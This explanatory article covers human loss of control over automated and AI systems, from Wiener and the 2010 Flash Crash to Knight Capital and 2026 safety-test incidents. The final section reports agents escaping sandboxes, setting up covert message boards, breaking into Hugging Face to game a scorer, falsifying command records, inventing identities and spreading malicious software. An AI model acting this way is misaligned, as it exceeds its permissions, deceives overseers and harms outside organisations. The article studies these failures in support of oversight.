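# Artificial intelligence and the loss of human control over autonomous systems

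## What it means for people to control a machine, and to lose control of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work which otherwise requires human perception, language or judgement. Some of these systems respond only when a person asks them something, while others choose actions and carry them out. The people responsible for a system that acts have control of it if they can direct it, correct it and stop it in time to make a difference. Loss of control means that they no longer have that ability. The loss may last for seconds or be permanent, and its consequences range from a nuisance to, in the worst outcomes that some researchers think possible, human extinction.

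Two papers published about two months apart in 1960 already expressed the hope and the fear about people's control of machines. In the hopeful one, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) foresaw a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, calculating and plotting graphs, which a machine could do for him. He also saw systems emerging in which people helped the machine, mainly by doing the jobs that nobody had managed to automate. He did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines might in time outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the years of useful partnership before then might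 number 10 or 500.

The fear of losing control came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with checkers programs that adjusted their strategy using records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Its designer might work out why it played as it did, but perhaps only long after the game. A machine that acts faster than people think can do damage in that interval, even if it is no cleverer than its makers. Human criticism of the machine would then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

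Wiener also concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really have. His example was a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum output. Nothing in the factory breaks down, but the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

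Seventeen years later, in *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) described a slower way for people to lose control of technology. A society that chooses to run its kitchens, hospitals and factories on electricity must then build power stations, train engineers and secure fuel. Each technique needs others before it will work, and people rearrange their lives to supply them. In the end they depend on systems of transport, food and communication "for which there are no readily available alternatives". This process does not require a machine with a will of its own, and Winner said outright that no "occult force" was at work. He observed that the question of people's freedom seldom comes up, because nobody has forbidden them anything.

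Winner himself quoted the obvious reply to his argument. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, had written that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway technology hides the officials and managers who make the decisions. Winner granted that his own approach was one-sided. Melman is surely right that somebody approved each power station, but dependence on a system limits what those people can do about it later. An official with full authority to shut down a system that a city's hospitals run on cannot, for most purposes, use that authority.

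### The parts of control

To control a machine, people need to know what it is doing, be able to change its course, be able to stop it, and have time to do these things before the harm is done. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If a car's speedometer sticks at 50 kilometres an hour while the car is doing 90, the driver takes the bend too fast even though the steering and brakes work. If the steering locks, the driver can see the bend and brake, but cannot follow the road. If the brakes fail, the driver can steer round obstacles for a while, but cannot stop. Even in a car with no fault, a driver going 50 kilometres an hour cannot stop for a deer that jumps out ten metres ahead, because the car covers about 14 metres in the second or so it takes to get a foot to the brake.

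The loss of control that people most easily overlook is a loss of feedback, as when a speedometer sticks. Wiener compared it to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because he can no longer sense his body's position. An off switch is likewise of little use to an operator who lacks the feedback to know when to press it.

Safety engineers express the same idea more formally. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of their methods to AI. In this method, a controller (a person, an organisation or a program) keeps a process within set limits, and safety problems arise when the process leaves them. This can happen even when every component behaves exactly as its makers intended, as in Wiener's factory. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sorts the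 causes into four groups. In the first, the controller has correct information but gives the wrong order. In the second, it gives the wrong order because its information is false or late. In the third, the order is right but never gets through. In the fourth, the order gets through but the process does not respond, like a car on ice. The example of the car with faulty parts leaves out the first group because it does not count the driver as a part, though the driver can be tired, distracted or badly trained.

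### Tools, agents and the person in the loop

An AI tool works only when a person asks it to, and leaves the decisions and actions to that person. For example, someone who uses a program to translate a letter reads the translation and decides whether to send it. An AI agent is an AI model that uses other software to pursue a goal over many steps. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one.

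Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly continues it. Developers train the model further to follow instructions, but by itself it can only produce text. If someone asks it to book a train ticket, it can write out how to book one but cannot book it. To turn the model into an agent, a developer adds a second, ordinary program. This program sends the model text that lists the available actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending an e-mail, and the format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then produces another request, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or reaches a limit set by the developer.

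The same model can be a tool in one product and an agent in another. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the "affordances" and the "permissions" that people give a system. Affordances are the system's means of affecting the world, such as a mailbox or a bank account. Permissions are what it may do with them, such as only draft messages or also send them without asking. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system no more of either than its task requires, which security specialists call the principle of least privilege. However, an agent that must ask before each step is slower, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that companies may face pressure to cut back on such limits when these add delay or expense.

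Autonomy also grows with the freedom a system has to interpret what people tell it. For example, a manager might tell an assistant program to clear tomorrow's calendar and leave it to decide what that involves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-grade scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

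- Under *explicit control* the program follows the order to the letter and cancels everything, a hospital appointment included.
- Under *implicit control* it applies common sense and leaves the hospital appointment alone.
- Under *intention-based control* it works from a model of what the manager is after, which is a free day to finish a report, and so it keeps the one meeting that the report depends on.
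- Under *delegated control* no order comes at all. The program clears the day because, on its estimate, the manager would approve.

Neither end of this scale is safe. Yampolskiy objects that literal obedience produces harmful results when orders are careless, and that no system can obey the order "Disobey me". He objects to full delegation because the system then no longer follows human commands. Between the two ends, a system becomes less predictable as it gains good sense, and people cannot reliably control a system they cannot predict.

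Military and legal writing often uses a second set of terms, which describe the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, somebody must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself, but somebody watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the system's actions or supervises them. An arrangement can fit one of these terms and still work badly. A clerk who must approve 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each, which may be too short for a real check. A supervisor on the loop, like Wiener's motorist, can intervene effectively only if the system is slow enough and its display clear enough. *Human oversight* usually means both the duty and the ability to watch a system, understand its output, override it and halt it.

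### How researchers and governments define the loss

There is no agreed definition of loss of control, and existing definitions differ mostly on whether people can regain control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, describes "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which includes a lapse that engineers fix the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much narrower definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sensibly bases its emergency planning on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery, since a recovery plan is useful only where recovery is possible. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think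 tank, defines loss of control by whether the operator can still contain unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which quotes that definition, treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails is technically a case.

"Loss of control" can cover anything from a rude chatbot to the end of civilisation, so Stix and colleagues propose two scales for grading it. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these scales and marked off three regions. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.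 *Strict* loss of control is permanent and of the highest severity, such as human extinction.

The scheme is useful, but its measurements are rough. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the two scales are less independent than they look. They also describe their boundaries as inexact. The chart has no name for the corner where harm is mild at any given moment but very hard to reverse. The dependence Winner describes belongs there, as does gradual disempowerment, the slow transfer of decisions from people to AI systems. Stix and colleagues leave out gradual disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain.

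That omission follows a distinction found in most of the literature between active and passive loss of control. In *active* loss, the system itself undermines control by disabling monitoring, hiding what it has done or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss, people stop exercising control. They hand decisions to AI systems because competitors do so or because the systems have earned their trust, and after a while the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

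Most of the research is on active loss of control. According to the 2026 Report, this requires a system that can undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely on how likely these conditions are to occur together. In laboratory trials, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 such studies and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than of the probability. Their main criticism was that the test conditions were artificial, and no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. All 19 studies cover models available by mid-2025, a year before the July 2026 incidents in which agents under test acted against real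 organisations.

Active loss of control also involves *alignment*, the extent to which a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Alignment is easy to confuse with control. Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that people may also keep control of a badly aligned one if the safeguards are strong enough. This is reassuring about active loss, but less so about passive loss, where the system may do just what its users want but they have stopped checking it.

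### Losing control when no machine gains it

These definitions all concern whether people control the AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the starting point should instead be whether people keep control over the things they care about, such as food, courts or friendships. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry despite a splendid harvest.

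On their account, anyone in control needs four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety; and an organisation whose parts work towards roughly the same ends. AI can damage any of the four without acquiring control of anything. Their examples include courts swamped with fabricated evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. The editors of such a journal still want to publish sound work and still have the same reviewers, but the reviewers can no longer read everything. Bad papers get through, and the editors lose some control over what their journal prints.

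The definition's obvious weakness is its breadth. By this standard, junk mail has caused loss of control for decades, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses "have existed for a long time". A regulator who adopted the definition would struggle to say which cases deserve an emergency response, and Stix and colleagues warn that using the term loosely invites false alarms. In some settings, the older question of whether people can control the machine comes first. If an agent can switch parts of a power grid on and off, people keep their electricity only if they can control the agent.

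The two kinds of loss call for different remedies, though, which is why the wider definition is useful. An off switch would not help the journal's editors, because each fake paper comes from a different person using an ordinary AI tool that did as its user asked, and there is no single system to stop. The editors need more reviewers or a cap on submissions.

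## Automated trading: crashes in minutes and the brakes built afterwards

A financial exchange is a single system that somebody can stop, and exchanges have long experience of software that acts faster than people can follow. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the American futures markets, put the electronic share of trades on those markets at 88 per cent (*Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*, 2010). The trading programs were much simpler than AI agents. They followed rules that people had written and had no goal beyond buying and selling as instructed. People still lost control of them for about 20 minutes in 2010 and 45 minutes in 2012.

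### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A share-index future is a contract whose price follows an index of share prices. An investor who owns many shares and fears that prices will fall can sell these futures as insurance, which is quicker than selling the shares. One of the most heavily traded, the E-Mini, follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

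At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Greek government debt, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wrote the official account, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. The regulators did not name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that press reports had identified it as Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas.

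The group used a program that split the order into small pieces. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration. The sale took 20 minutes. The same group had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

Limiting the fund's sales to 9 per cent of trading volume did not keep them modest on 6 May, because heavy trading did not mean that many investors wanted to buy. The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold, and began to sell them off at 2:41. The fund's program counted this trading as volume too. If 10,000 contracts changed hands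 in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next, and if traders passed the same contracts around five times in that minute, it would sell 4,500, although no new investor had appeared. The faster it sold, the more contracts the high-frequency traders had to get rid of. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

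Meanwhile the market was running out of real buyers. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, reports that standing orders to buy E-Minis fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 some five minutes later. Traders watching the orders closest to the current price would have noticed little, because those stayed steady for most of the day while orders at lower prices disappeared.

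The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. At 2:45:28, the CME's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through, according to the Institute for Financial Markets. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb.

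The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, and sold more than half of its contracts after the low point, while prices were rising. This makes it hard to blame the order alone, and Waddell & Reed pointed out that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day. Berman replied that the order did its damage by changing how other firms' programs behaved, an effect that took several minutes to build up. His explanation fits the timing better than the view that one seller caused the crash or that the sale was harmless.

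Many shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening, and many of these pauses began at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Many firms stayed out of the market. Some sell orders met only stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that dealers posted just to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in America, was down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Berman remarked that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million to buy it at the first of those discounts.

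By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and the main indices closed down about 3 per cent. Each firm that paused had kept control of its own program, but together the pauses left the market without buyers. Berman compared the situation to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people cannot see.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

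Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split each into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident back nine years to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code in place. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once a parent order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

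In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that was to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when installing the update, and Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The result was 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

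When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and had no link to the program that sent the orders. The technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and Power Peg started up on those as well. Safety engineers would class this as a wrong order given on false information. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses from growing, but Knight had never told its technicians when to do that. After about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

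### How the brakes work, and how well

The SEC's Market Access Rule, which brokers had to follow from July 2011, requires them to check orders automatically before they reach the exchange. The checks must block an order if it would take the broker or a customer past a set financial limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

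Knight was already subject to this rule at the time of its accident. It had checks at earlier stages, but none compared the orders leaving SMARS, where the fault lay, with those going in. Its reviewers had listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data, and it had repaired only the system involved. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The accident supports requiring the missing check, but does not support relying on firms to certify themselves.

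The CME's five-second pause guards against a chain reaction among stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a given level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. When the exchange's software detects such a chain, it pauses trading for five to ten seconds, according to the CFTC. Traders call any automatic halt like this a circuit breaker.

The stock market already had circuit breakers that stopped trading on every exchange at once, but they depended on the Dow Jones index of large companies. After 2:30 p.m. the index had to fall by 20 per cent to trigger them, and none took effect on 6 May. There was no halt for a single share that applied on every exchange. The New York Stock Exchange did slow down trading in Procter & Gamble and some other shares, but according to the CME Group, orders went to other exchanges and the prices kept falling.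 The CME had an interest in drawing attention to the stock exchanges, since the fall had begun on its own market, and the traders whom Berman's colleagues interviewed did not blame the slowdown for their withdrawal. Still, the slowdown did not stop the fall. Under a rule that the SEC approved in June 2010, if a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every market had to stop trading it for at least five minutes. Its home exchange then restarted trading with an auction.

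These pauses occurred in about a dozen stocks in the first few months, and Berman judged the trial a success. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) was more critical, because a single mistaken trade could set off a pause that did nothing to prevent it, and because trading stayed shut for the full five minutes even if buyers came back at once.

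The committee therefore recommended adding price bands, which American exchanges began to phase in during April 2013. The exchange calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far from it. If the average is $100 and the band is 5 per cent, nobody can sell below $95. If the market gets stuck at that limit and traders do not submit acceptable orders within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Bands prevent one-cent trades but do not supply buyers, and Berman warned that they treat "only the symptom".

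Trading halts have had mixed results since then. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual securities nearly 1,300 times, and the repeated halts made it harder for traders to work out what many funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator withdrew the rule after four trading days. In the United States, 15-minute market-wide halts took effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and on three of those days prices closed below their level at the halt. Pauses work best when the trading itself causes the trouble, and the advisory committee had already doubted in 2011 that five seconds would be enough if bad news was driving a fall.

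The last brake is the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders on every exchange at once. European Union law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since January 2018. It would have helped Knight only in part, because cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders unless somebody also disconnected it.

### AI as a normal technology

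The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control AI with measures much like these. The paper was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is unrelated to Knight Capital. They accept that AI will become more capable, but they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They argue that people lose control only if they let capability turn into power. A program able to send a million orders an hour can do little damage if the broker's checks block everything after the first thousand.

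Narayanan and Kapoor think two popular safeguards can help only a little. If a person must approve every action, people start approving without checking, or the business goes to a competitor that skips this step. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is unreliable because the harm often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a model asked for a persuasive e-mail cannot tell whether it is for advertising or fraud. They prefer to give each system only the permissions it needs, monitor it so that a person steps in when it behaves oddly, make its actions reversible where possible, and add circuit breakers and fail-safes, which put a faulty system into a safe condition.

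Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of this unprompted, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They note that among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo prospered while Cruise and Uber's unit did not. Knight fits the pattern too, as its parent company merged with a rival within a year of the accident. But the accident also affected other investors, who bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators must act when a company can push the consequences of poor safety on to others, and that regulators were slow to do so with social media.

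Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but maintain that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need "serious reforms". They want resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from failures, to become central to AI policy, with alignment as one defence among many.

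The Flash Crash supports both parts of that view of institutions. The CFTC had records of every futures trade by the next morning, and the first of the new trading pauses for individual shares were in place within five weeks. But the SEC needed about three months to assemble comparable records for shares, because each exchange kept them in its own format.

Resilience of this kind depends on surviving the first failure. Regulators could learn from the 2010 crash because prices recovered within the hour and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk whose true probability may be zero. They add that a system must perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. That safeguard can fail because a good record is evidence only of how a system behaves in the conditions it has already faced.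 Power Peg had worked properly until Knight retired it, and it became dangerous because engineers later changed the program around it.

An exchange also has an easier job than someone supervising an AI agent, because it can define trouble as a number, such as a 10 per cent price move in five minutes. Nobody has a comparable threshold for an agent copying confidential files at an ordinary speed, and no authority can undo the disclosure afterwards.

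Trading programs do not look for ways round a halt. The fund's program had no instructions for evading the five-second pause, and resumed selling when it ended. An AI agent that fails at one method will often try another, and it may treat a safeguard as one more obstacle. OpenAI's models did so in 2026, when they broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) attributes the break-in to a lack of reflection rather than to rebellion. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to watch it. They may be right, but a brake for agents has to work against a system that is searching for gaps, and the record of the financial brakes offers little evidence on whether one would.

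Even ordinary software avoided the New York slowdown in 2010 by sending orders to whichever exchange would take them. Regulators closed that gap by making all the exchanges stop together, which they could do because every exchange answered to the SEC. No single authority has that power over the computers that run AI agents. Like brokers, banks and cloud companies could refuse any request above a set limit from agents that need to pay for things or rent computing power. They would have much less control over an agent that runs on its owner's machine and needs only an internet connection.

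## The 2026 safety tests in which AI agents acted against real organisations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during safety tests. Each test measured how well a model could break into computer systems. Developers use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. They usually switch off the filters that block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do.

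In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for nearly two months but did not stop the tests until six days after the break-in ended.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed, and when

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

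The first signs came in May, while OpenAI was training new research models. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that needed a file it could not reach and, on 12 May, left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplied agents with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had got past the limits on internet access, partly by using information from the board. At about that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

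On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable. Security staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

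OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the managers who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or realise what the agents' messages meant. The company said in August that it was still reviewing how this had happened, but it explained it partly by saying that the behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. The type of test may also have misled staff, who expect to see suspicious activity in a hacking exercise. Staff at Knight Capital had generally not read the e-mails that warned of the accident there, whereas people at OpenAI read the June alert, traced it to the right source and let the test go on.

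### The break-in and its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and, as KQED reported, described more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

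OpenAI's security tool raised another alert just after noon Universal Time on 19 July, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings and discovered that they had been investigating the same credentials. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had gone about a week without knowing that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

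By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down, but they later found one more version in use and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it decided to. Until then, it had received too little feedback and had not acted on what it did receive.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examine the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

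Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it, so they did not need to break into Hugging Face for the answers. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

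The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the researchers found that an agent had run a different command from the one recorded. The changes were small, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they were meant to mislead the scorer, not people. But they would also mislead a supervisor who relied on the same records.

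### The causes that OpenAI names

AI systems had cheated in training before. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring program can reward only what it measures, so a model can get a high score in a way its developers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In an old example from OpenAI, a system learning to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

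OpenAI found more elaborate cases when it reviewed its training records. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score, so the training made such behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly tried to search for hidden files and test the limits of the sandbox.

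This does not prove that rewarded cheating led to the attack, but an experiment at Anthropic supports the connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, although an ordinary training run contains a much smaller share of faulty tasks.

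Many of the ExploitGym tasks may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board.

Agents also took on goals from one another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to help the group. Another agent considered running code on Hugging Face's systems but wrote in its reasoning that this would be unauthorised harm. It paused until a different agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as permission. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an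 official tool, and believes this training led to their habit of setting up unofficial channels.

Some agents refused to take part. One described the attack as "clearly unethical" and left. When an agent proposed e-mailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another told it not to without explicit consent. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90 per cent joined it.

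Many of the agents that joined the attack had recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, and many wrote about whether it was acceptable before carrying on. This complicates Archer and Suhendra's view that the break-in came from a lack of reflection. They are right that it was not a rebellion, since the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them.

The last cause was that OpenAI had left safeguards off. It did not run these tests with the automated monitors it already used in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. Those monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look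 for. The events of 27 June also show that an earlier alert would not have been enough by itself.

### The tests at AISI, Anthropic and Meta

Unlike OpenAI's agents, AISI's had permission to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

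In the worst run, the agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected them on 28 July. Staff then shut down all the runs within an hour.

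AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

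After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All six took place in test environments run by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models behaved.

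- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it came to recognise that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programs. Its reasoning noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was not. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed the software. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
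- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that its target was real, and stopped.

The affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents. The earliest incident then known dated from April, and Representative Casar's office (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that it had gone undetected for about three months. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, in a set of runs that the company's first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

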